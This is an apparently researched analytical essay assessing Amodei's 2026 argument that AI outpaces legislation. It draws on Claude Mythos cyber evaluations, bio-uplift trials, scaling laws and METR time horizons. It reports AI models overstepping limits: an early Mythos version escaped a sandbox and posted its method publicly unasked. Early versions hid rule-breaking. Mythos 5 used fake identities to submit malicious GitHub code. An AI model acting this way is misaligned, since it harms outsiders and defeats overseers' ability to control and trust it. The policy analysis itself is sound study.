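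On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other AI companies to have models of Claude Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings after almost five months, of which Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed. That is under 1 percent, but the low share is partly explained by the total including minor flaws and findings that nobody had yet reviewed. His comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3 percent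 that. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, about twice as many as its ledger. Garrity's company sells vulnerability data and so competes with Anthropic for attention, but anyone can repeat his count from the public record.

### What the tests measured

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic tested exploit writing on an older version of Firefox with some of the browser's defences removed. In 250 trials, it gave its models crashes that Opus 4.6 had already discovered and asked them to turn a crash into control of the program. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had managed this twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it reliably, although nearly all of its successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic took those two out, the model still beat its predecessors.

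The most useful outside tests came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. Such puzzles test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

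AISI then tested a newer version of the model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, of an industrial system, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed the second simulation every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a model can handle was doubling every 4.7 months, and both new models were well above that trend. It is hard to tell how far above, because AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

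These networks had no defenders watching, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Similarly, an outside tester working for Anthropic found that the model could not discover any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted programs).

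The broadest assessment is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published the day after Amodei's essay. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

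Some observers had called OpenAI's model equal to Mythos. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cites outside testing that put GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model meant for security work, level with Mythos. Epoch attributes much of the disagreement over how the two models compare to comparisons that used an early version of Mythos Preview, or to tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

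Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations published 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 level. But Anthropic had just given out up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, confirmed one minor vulnerability among five findings. The security expert Bruce Schneier went further than Epoch in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), denying that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Epoch thinks the practical gain is mostly fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

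The capability is real, and a government body with no stake in Anthropic's sales has measured it. Whether it is of "strategic consequence" depends on what counts as strategic. A tool that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system is valuable to any intelligence service, even if it can't yet defeat an alert defender. But the tests were run on undefended networks, so "beyond doubt" is too strong.

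Amodei also makes the change look more sudden than it was. Mythos was seven months ahead of trend in April, so the trend would have produced a similar model by about November. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* called for urgent action on Mythos, but also pointed out that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025. Anyone who found Anthropic's extrapolations convincing in 2023 already had most of the argument for binding rules, so Mythos mainly helped to persuade people who do not trust extrapolation.

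### From capability to harm

When the essay appeared, there was little evidence that models like Mythos were doing damage. Early users told Axios that they still needed skilled people to direct the models and check the results. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) concluded that the fears were overstated, but one of its sources said that Mythos found more than earlier models did, and with simpler instructions, which lowers the barrier for beginners. Sceptics pointed out at the time that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 without any cyber catastrophe.

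Figures for the first half of the year were also reassuring. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), from Garrity's company VulnCheck, found that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 published flaws discovered with AI tools, or 1.3 percent, almost the same as the 1.4 percent for all flaws. But the count covers only flaws that somebody reported, usually to get them fixed. An attacker who finds one with AI keeps it secret, so the comparison is little evidence about the danger Amodei has in mind. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) looked at attacks instead and found that criminals were mostly using AI to help with what they already did.

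In November, Google attributed what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers, whose system worked fast but left obvious traces (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026). The same month, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). In December, Microsoft linked an AI attack tool to a break-in at an internet provider, where the intruders compromised three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026).

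The public tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 177 reported AI-assisted attacks in 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 in all of 2025. AI carried out part of the attack itself in 79 of the 177, up from 13 of the 80 in 2025. The tracker includes only published reports, and some of the increase must come from more people looking for such attacks. Mythos also cannot explain all of the increase, since the list goes back to 2023.

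Amodei forecast harm in June, and some had occurred by December, though it is still far from the disruption of the financial sector that he warned about. The slow repairs are the best reason to expect worse. A flaw is most dangerous between when an attacker can find it and when users install the fix, and Mythos-class models reduce the time it takes to find flaws much more than the time it takes to fix them.

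### Could disclosure have dealt with it?

SB 53 had been in force for three months when Anthropic announced the model, but it would not have prevented a general release. It may not have required Anthropic to assess the main danger either, because the only cyberattacks it covers are those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It arguably does not cover attacks that a criminal directs step by step, or most of the misuse that Anthropic feared.

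Disclosure still achieved a lot. Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for a model it was not selling, and AISI and Epoch could test or dispute the company's claims within weeks. Governments took notice, and the Trump administration soon moved towards a larger federal role in testing. Without the publicity, Amodei would have had far less evidence to cite in June. But much of this went beyond what the law requires, and AISI could test the model only because Anthropic let it.

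It is harder to say what a less cautious company would have done. Anthropic markets itself on safety, and a model described as "too dangerous to release" is also good advertising. Anthropic could also still earn money from the model while restricting it, because partners pay for it once their credits run out. A rival that was short of money or behind its competitors would have had weaker reasons to hold back, and no American law would have required it to. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. If that was true, the public's protection depended on whether the first company to build one chose to restrict it.

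OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 complicates this argument, because the model matched an early version of Mythos Preview and the predicted wave of attacks did not follow. A regulator with the power to block releases would have had to decide whether a model three months ahead of trend was acceptable when one seven months ahead was not. The Mythos episode shows that somebody should be able to make that decision on the public's behalf, but not which models they should block.

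A rule about releases would also not have settled who gets early access. Anthropic chose about 50 organisations, then 150 more, and so decided whose software would be repaired first. It took sensible advice, including from the US government, but a hospital supplier left off the list had nobody to appeal to. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might be better placed to do this work in the medium term.

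### From cyber risk to biology and autonomy

Amodei writes that biological risks "may soon follow" cyber risks, and that serious autonomy risks, those from AI systems acting on their own, "may not be far behind". Much of his case for compulsory testing depends on these cautious predictions, because cyberattack is only one of the four risks he wants it to cover.

The best argument for the inference is that Mythos's hacking ability may have come from general improvement in coding and reasoning. If so, further general improvement could produce dangerous ability in biology without anyone aiming for it. But the system card contains evidence against a quick transfer, because Mythos made only modest progress in biology despite its large gains in hacking.

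Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no weapons background, to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus by a published method. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve participants who had Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who had Opus 4.6. Nobody wrote a protocol without a fatal error, and Anthropic had set its threshold for concern at fewer than 1.8. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the groups were small and participants using an older model, Opus 4.5, had averaged 5.6 errors in a trial that gave them an extra day. Even someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which is difficult for experts too.

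In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists rated how much the model would help someone plan a biological or chemical catastrophe, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. The specialists found that it summarised research quickly but was poor at telling good ideas from hopeless ones, and that it tended to build on a user's bad plan instead of challenging it.

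Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate about biological weapons covered the next two to three years. With three months of that period left, Anthropic's trials found that Mythos was a useful assistant but still made critical mistakes. That is evidence against his timing, but not against the concern itself. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, so it used automatic filters to block dangerous requests. Amodei adds in a footnote that biology may be much harder to manage than hacking, because attackers have a strong advantage and a catastrophe could be far worse. There is also no equivalent of a software patch for the human immune system. The possible scale of the harm is a good reason to require tests before the evidence is conclusive, but that reason depends little on the Mythos results.

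The case for autonomy risk was stronger in June than Amodei's wording suggests. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that behaved most as the company intends, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk. The company compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who takes clients to more dangerous places than a novice would.

In one test, researchers told an early version to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the person in charge. It did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions also broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic believes the model was pursuing its assigned tasks recklessly and had no hidden goal. Anthropic saw no cases this severe in the final version, but it admitted that it had not known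 how risky the early versions were when it gave them to its staff.

The evidence was weaker for automated research, the fourth of Amodei's risks. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled the pace of its overall progress, since experiments also need computing power. Only one of 18 staff members surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automated research, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. It relied largely on its staff's impressions because nearly all the formal tests had become too easy for the model.

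The next serious evidence concerned autonomy rather than biology. In July, the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, AISI was evaluating Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic had released the day before Amodei's essay. During the evaluation, the model created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a public site where developers share software. Anthropic called the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). The safety test had put outsiders at risk even though an experienced government institute ran it. Amodei's proposal would make such tests compulsory for every model above a set amount of computing power, so it would need rules for containing the tests as well as for judging the results.

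## June 2026: the essay's argument, step by step

Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The company released a proposal for testing frontier models and a plan for dealing with job losses alongside the essay. The essay covers five policy areas, but most of the argument about speed is in the opening, the first area (regulation and public safety) and the close.

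### Treebeard and the Hobbits

Amodei begins with a side plot from *The Lord of the Rings*. Two Hobbits, from a small and impatient people, try to get Treebeard to defend his forest from an army that is cutting it down. Amodei describes Treebeard as "a wise but ponderous sentient tree" who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* likens Treebeard to the political system, the Hobbits to those who raised the alarm early, such as Anthropic, and the army to the threat from unregulated AI.

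The slow greeting comes from Peter Jackson's 2002 film *The Two Towers*, not from J. R. R. Tolkien's book. In the film, Treebeard calls a meeting of his kind, the Ents, to decide whether to go to war with the wizard Saruman, who commands the army. The meeting starts in daylight, and after nightfall Treebeard tells the Hobbits that the Ents have "only just finished saying...good morning", according to Scrite's transcript, *LOTR 2 Script* (2024). Amodei exaggerates slightly, since these Ents were greeting a whole assembly, not one tree. In the book, as quoted in Anduin, Marquette University's online Tolkien database, a Hobbit named Pippin cannot understand the Ents' language and only idly wonders whether they have got any further than "Good Morning".

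The two versions also differ in how the Ents decide. In the book they meet for three days. Treebeard explains, in another passage in Anduin, that Ents take less time to decide than to go over all the facts. On the third day they march on Isengard, Saruman's fortress. Treebeard admits that they were roused sooner than he expected but denies that they were hasty. The thought that doom would find them even at home, he says in the text on Anduin, had "long been growing in our hearts".

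In the film, the Ents talk into the night and refuse to fight. Treebeard is carrying the Hobbits home when Pippin talks him into a detour past Isengard, where Treebeard sees the stumps of trees he had known since they were acorns. According to Tolkien Gateway's *The Last March of the Ents*, he summons the other Ents with a great cry, and they set off at once. They break a dam and flood the fortress.

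Amodei leaves out this part of the story, although it bears on his argument. In the book, the slow part is going over the facts, which fits his defence of transparency laws because a legislature that already has the facts can decide sooner. In the film, careful deliberation produces the wrong answer, and the Ents change their minds only when they see the damage. That is closer to Anthropic's 2024 warning that an accident could lead to a hasty law. In both versions, the Ents have an easier task than Congress because they need to win only one battle against one enemy. Congress has to write rules that still work years later, and its members disagree about what the danger is.

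The comparison also flatters Anthropic, which helps build the technology it warns about, whereas the Hobbits did not help build Saruman's army. The newsletter writer Ojha, in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, likens Amodei to someone selling rocket fuel while begging for a fire code. Ojha still thinks he is sincere, partly because he made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead of Anthropic. His warnings have been consistent, but his remedies less so, going from compulsory tests in 2023 to disclosure in 2025 and back to compulsory tests in 2026. Anthropic also had a new financial interest in its public image, because it had filed a draft for a stock market listing at the start of June, as The Decoder notes.

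### The argument in six steps

After Treebeard, Amodei states the problem in one sentence. In the several years that Congress can take to act, he writes, "AI can go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses." The rest of the argument can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI improves exponentially, and another year or two of the same growth would probably produce powerful AI. (The growth so far is an empirical claim; the rest is a forecast.)
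2. Legislation takes years, often for good reason, because governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. (The delay is an empirical claim; whether it is justified is a judgement.)
3. In 2023 and 2024 the risks were foreseeable but too unclear for precise rules, and few policymakers wanted any. (Partly history, partly judgement.)
4. The best policies at that stage were therefore those that kept options open or gave a better view of what was coming, such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs. (Judgement.)
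5. The risks are now clear. (Empirical for cyberattacks; a forecast for biology and autonomy.)
6. Therefore the rules must become binding, and what governments are doing so far is at least a year behind. (Conclusion.)

The forecast in the first premise relies on scaling laws, which Amodei describes as predicting an exponential increase in general cognitive ability with more computing power. That description is loose, because the measured laws relate computing power to a model's error in predicting text. The error falls by a roughly constant fraction with each tenfold increase in computing power. Growth becomes exponential over time because companies keep multiplying the computing power. Getting from better prediction to the skills of a Nobel Prize winner takes a further step. Amodei makes the forecast conditional on the laws continuing to hold.

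Amodei's dates also imply that by "several years" he means five or six, the time AI would take to go from a toy to a country of geniuses. He writes that AI models could barely produce a coherent line of code four years earlier, and that powerful AI is likely in a year or two if the trend holds. Congress often passes laws in less than five years, so his claim is true only of legislation that moves slowly or starts late. His wording allows for this, since he says only that Congress *can* take several years.

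To support the third premise, Amodei recalls that someone looking only at what AI could do at the time might have taken it for something like a consumer app or cryptocurrency. This explains policymakers' reluctance, but it does not show that precise rules were impossible, since SB 1047 had already named most of the dangers on Amodei's 2026 list.

The argument depends most on its fifth premise. Mythos Preview is good evidence that AI can find and exploit software flaws. On biology and autonomy, Amodei offers only cautious predictions, yet a few paragraphs later he writes that "the risks are clearly here". In June 2026 that was a fair description of only one of the four risks he wanted to regulate. For the other three, he could have argued more soundly that a government can require a test without proof of a danger, because the purpose of the test is to find out whether the danger exists. Blocking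 a release does require evidence, some of which the test would supply.

### "At least a year out of step"

Amodei was pleased that policymakers had become more willing to act and that other AI companies were adopting positions Anthropic had held for years. But he worried that these early actions were "at least a year out of step with AI's rapid progress". He doesn't explain how he arrived at a year. At the growth rates he gave the Senate in 2023, the effective computing power behind a new model would grow 6- to 20-fold in a year.

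He probably means that governments in June 2026 were adopting policies suited to the models of June 2025. This fits his own record, since he was asking for transparency laws in June 2025. But his record also means slow institutions are only part of the explanation. Amodei was still recommending limited rules in January 2026, and Anthropic had announced the model that he says settled the matter only two months before he published the essay. Even a Congress that had followed Anthropic's advice exactly would have been behind.

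### What the conclusion needs

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion depends on further assumptions. One is that binding rules would reduce the danger. If an American authority blocks a model and a foreign company releases a similar one a few months later, the public gains little more than those months. The delay may still be worthwhile, since Project Glasswing used a similar one to repair software. Another assumption is that the rules would prevent more harm than they cause by holding back useful models. Amodei acknowledges that regulation can reduce a technology's benefits and discourage innovation, but he doesn't try to estimate either effect for AI.

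The slowness of legislation also does not justify any particular law. Someone who accepts that legislation is slow could want Congress to give an agency broad discretion, so that Congress never has to legislate on AI again, or could prefer to leave AI to the states and the courts. Slowing AI down could also close the gap, but the June essay does not consider this option, which Amodei took up only in September.

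### Would a law for today's risks be out of date when it passed?

If Congress took three years to pass a bill drafted in June 2026, it would pass in mid-2029. By Amodei's forecast, powerful AI would then have existed for a year or more. Ojha warns that a late policy may "arrive to a different world".

Amodei's proposal looks especially vulnerable to this objection. He wants to limit the power to block releases to four named risks, but he warns in a footnote to the same essay that fixed lists of safety requirements miss some of the biggest dangers. The limit is meant to prevent abuse, since an official who could block a model for any reason might use the power to punish a company the government disliked. But if a fifth danger appeared, the authority could do nothing about it until Congress amended the law.

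Amodei answers that governments should "design policies for the dangers that are emerging today" and lay the foundations for a faster response to later ones. This works better for the list of dangers than it may seem, because "loss of control" and "automated R&D" are broad headings, and whoever carries out the tests could revise the tests without changing the headings. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's accompanying framework would have the government review which models the rules cover at least once a year. The framework would eventually replace the computing-power threshold with one based on capabilities, since developers will probably need less computing power over time to build a dangerous model. On the page introducing the framework, Anthropic also suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter approach and adapt it as models advance and evaluators gain experience. An agency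 that already has staff and legal powers can respond to a new danger sooner than one Congress has yet to create.

The essay is much weaker on what to do about more dangerous systems. Amodei mainly compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. But he limits this comparison to "the current stage of the exponential". He writes that the most powerful systems may, "perhaps relatively soon", look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten humanity as a whole. Governments might then need more aggressive measures than the ones he proposes.

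This comparison implies a different kind of law. Aviation authorities inspect a design before it carries passengers, but they let companies build and test prototypes. Governments control who may produce or possess weapons-grade uranium at all, because it is dangerous before anyone uses it. A similar law for AI would control training a model and storing its weights, before anyone asks to release it. Amodei does not describe such measures, or say what evidence would show when they were needed or who would decide. If they needed a new statute, Congress would have to start again when AI was improving even faster.

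He leaves this open because the measures he now proposes were hard to target in 2024, and the next ones would be just as hard to target now. "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves," he writes. But the same reasoning led Anthropic to hold back in 2024, and Amodei thinks governments are now at least a year late. If he is right that AI is improving exponentially, waiting for the next danger to become clear will be worse than it was the first time, because AI will advance further during the delay.

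Legislators can get around this problem by writing a conditional law, in which stricter duties take effect when a test shows a specified ability. Congress would then debate those duties in advance and not have to repeat the debate in an emergency. Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy works this way. Such a law could still set the wrong condition, as Amodei's footnote on that policy suggests, but an agency could correct a poorly chosen threshold faster than Congress could pass a new act. The essay does not propose this for frontier models, which is surprising because Amodei and Anthropic recommend this kind of advance planning in other policy areas.

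### Drug approval: the same premise, the opposite request

Amodei applies the speed argument to four other areas: scientific innovation, the economy, civil liberties and geopolitics. For scientific innovation, it leads him to ask for less regulatory resistance. He expects AI to produce many more drug candidates, including entirely new kinds of treatment, and fears they will overwhelm the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterpart. A candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, partly, he says, because the agencies assume that most candidates don't work or aren't safe.

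Some of the gain would come without any reform. The number of patients a trial needs falls with roughly the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. To achieve the rest, Amodei wants the agencies to accept AI simulation and analysis in place of some slow experiments, once these methods work. AI might predict whether a drug is toxic, so that companies need not test it on several species of animal. It might also model how untreated patients would have fared, so that a trial needs fewer volunteers in its comparison group. He also wants more use of surrogate endpoints, early measurements such as a blood marker that stand in for the outcome patients care about. Finally, he asks for "more radical and flexible" routes to accelerated approval and warns regulators against "excessive skepticism".

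This seems to conflict with his first section, where drug regulation is one of his three models for regulating AI. Ojha accepts stricter review for models alongside faster review for science, because otherwise the risks of AI would compound quickly while its benefits did not. The two requests are compatible if mistakes in approving drugs and models cause different kinds of harm. A bad drug harms the patients who take it, and a regulator can withdraw it. But if a model helps someone start an epidemic, it harms people who have never used it, and withdrawing the model does not end the epidemic.

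But Amodei's case for less scepticism depends on his forecast that AI-designed drugs will be safer and more effective, and regulators cannot know whether he is right before the trials. He concedes that drug candidates have often failed. Surrogate endpoints are particularly risky because a drug can improve the measurement without helping the patient. He recommends them most strongly for ageing and degenerative brain disease, where the real outcome takes longest to appear. His proposal to write standards for the new methods now is easier to defend. Regulators would decide in advance what evidence they would accept, and could then adopt a method as soon as it met the standard. His plan for nuclear-like AI systems lacks this kind of preparation.

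### Jobs, civil liberties and geopolitics

Amodei worries that AI may replace human work faster than people can find new jobs. He thinks the economy could grow very rapidly while the benefits go to a few, and that this combination might be hard to reverse. He suggests policies partly to buy time. Wage insurance would cover part or all of the lost income when people have to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives would reward employers who avoid layoffs. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would move to long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income.

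Anthropic's economic framework ties these steps to the unemployment rate, according to The Decoder. At around 5 percent, the government would introduce measures such as wage insurance and training subsidies. At around 10 percent, it would expand unemployment benefits, and above historic highs it would turn to new taxes and redistribution. The section on safety has no such conditional policy, perhaps partly because governments already publish an unemployment rate every month, while there is no agreed measure of how close an AI system is to threatening humanity.

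In the section on civil liberties, Amodei asks legislators to act before the danger exists. A fully automated drone army "sounds like science fiction today", he writes, but it could one day carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers would be more likely to refuse. A government could also use AI to infer every citizen's private thoughts from data that companies sell. These abuses could happen quickly or in secret. He therefore wants to ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, give courts or a legal panel an off switch for those used elsewhere, and stop the government from buying data in bulk for surveillance. He also wants anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. He wants checks on AI companies too, because he doubts that it is safe to fully entrust the technology to either companies or governments.

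Amodei does not worry here about getting ahead of himself, reasonably, because legislators can ban the use of armed drones against citizens without knowing how the drones will work. A safety standard for a future AI model requires technical knowledge that nobody has yet. This difference supports his caution about detailed standards, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out simpler rules, such as a ban on training certain systems without permission.

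Amodei thinks AI is improving exponentially, so a nation three years behind could find itself in the position of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and the equipment for making them, deny both to adversaries, and coordinate their safety rules. Coordinated rules would partly answer the objection that a developer elsewhere could release what an American regulator had blocked, but they would not bind developers outside the coalition. The Decoder calls the approach "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Amodei's concern about falling behind also complicates the case for binding rules, because if three years can decide a contest between nations, governments will hesitate over any rule that might delay them by a few months. He does not say how a regulator should weigh a safety problem against a lead over China.

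### Public worry and the window of opportunity

Near the end, Amodei "completely" rejects the view of some in his industry that AI has a public relations problem and needs "better marketing". He writes that people worry because they correctly perceive that the risks are real, not because AI executives have been too gloomy. He considers it his duty to be open about the risks, and he describes the resulting public concern as democratic accountability working as it should. But he fears the concern might turn into "formless anger and violence" instead of leading to solutions.

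Amodei is less willing to accept the public's stated objections to data centres. He treats hostility to them as largely a symbol of, or an outlet for, wider economic anxieties, though he agrees that AI companies should pay for any increase in electricity prices. But people who oppose a data centre near their home may simply object to the data centre itself. This matters because he is counting on public concern to support a particular set of laws, and voters who want cheaper electricity or no data centre may not care about testing for biological weapons.

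Amodei believes that policymakers have become unusually open to acting ahead of events because of clear evidence of the risks, early signs of how AI can help and harm the economy, and a "remarkable public backlash" against leaving AI unregulated. He also thinks that a broad coalition could pass pre-release model testing, chip export controls and help for displaced workers much faster than usual, because these policies appeal to common sense in both parties. "Treebeard and his forest are waking up," he writes. The line recalls a moment in the book, quoted in Anduin, when Pippin looks back during the march, sees groves of trees moving and wonders whether the forest is awake.

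The argument depends on this window. If Congress can move only at its usual pace, then by Amodei's own reasoning a new law will come too late, and the essay supports either despair or some other remedy. A faster Congress would ease that problem, but a legislature reacting to a public backlash may write the hasty law that Anthropic warned about in 2024. Amodei's solution is to offer a detailed proposal while attention is high, so that legislators in a hurry have something well thought out to pass.

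Attention may not last, either. In The Lord of the Rings, Treebeard expects the younger Ents to cool down when they stop for their evening drink, so he is content to let them march while they are roused. They reached Isengard that night, but a bill introduced in June 2026 had to get through committees, both chambers of Congress and the president's office, with midterm elections in November.

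## Testing the speed claim: how fast AI improves and how long laws take

Amodei's claim that AI outpaces Congress can be tested, because researchers have tracked AI's progress on timed tasks back to 2019 and the dates of bills are public. AI does improve faster than Congress usually legislates. But scaling laws explain less of AI's speed than Amodei suggests, and in several recent cases Congress passed the law quickly and the long delay came after the president signed it.

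### What the scaling laws predict

Amodei is a co-author of the best-known paper on scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes at OpenAI and measured the loss of each. Loss is a model's average error when it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. For models of the best size with enough data, the loss L depended on the computing power C used in training:

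L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computing divides the loss by 10^0.050, or about 1.12, which reduces it by 11 percent. A hundred times as much reduces it by 21 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing.

On its own, the formula describes diminishing returns, since each further 11 percent cut in prediction error, or loss, takes ten times as much computing power as the one before. Companies make up for this by multiplying their computing power. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that effective computing power was growing 6- to 20-fold a year. At that rate, the formula gives a loss that shrinks exponentially but slowly, by 9 to 14 percent a year.

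The pattern held over a more than ten-million-fold range of computing power. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend had to flatten before the loss reached zero. Later researchers added a constant for the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains. Why the loss follows a power law remains unclear, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

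The formula also contains no term for ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of heat. Without such a scale, Amodei's claim of "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" is hard to confirm or refute, so anyone testing it needs a substitute they can count.

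### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

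A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also fails at some two-hour tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

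Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks and found a similar long-run doubling time of 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

The tasks then became too easy for the newest models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They reported in November that horizons had reached up to 27 hours and were doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth from one hour to 27 in twenty months implies a doubling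 every 4.2 months, which is close to their estimate given that the tasks changed in between.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more trustworthy than its estimate of how long they are. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and was estimating the human times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

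A larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions, a program can usually score the result, and companies can train models on exactly that kind of task. In November METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that requires judgement, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

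Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. For the same models at 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His numbers imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks, since the staff's everyday requests were messy and some may have been impossible, while the benchmark's tasks are solvable. But a gap of that size is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as "three days of an employee's work".

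### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. Developers rarely publish the loss, a measure of prediction error, at this stage. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reported the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own code and argued that this number is the key to understanding progress in AI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If computing power grows steadily, the 2020 formula relating it to loss predicts that the fall will gradually slow.

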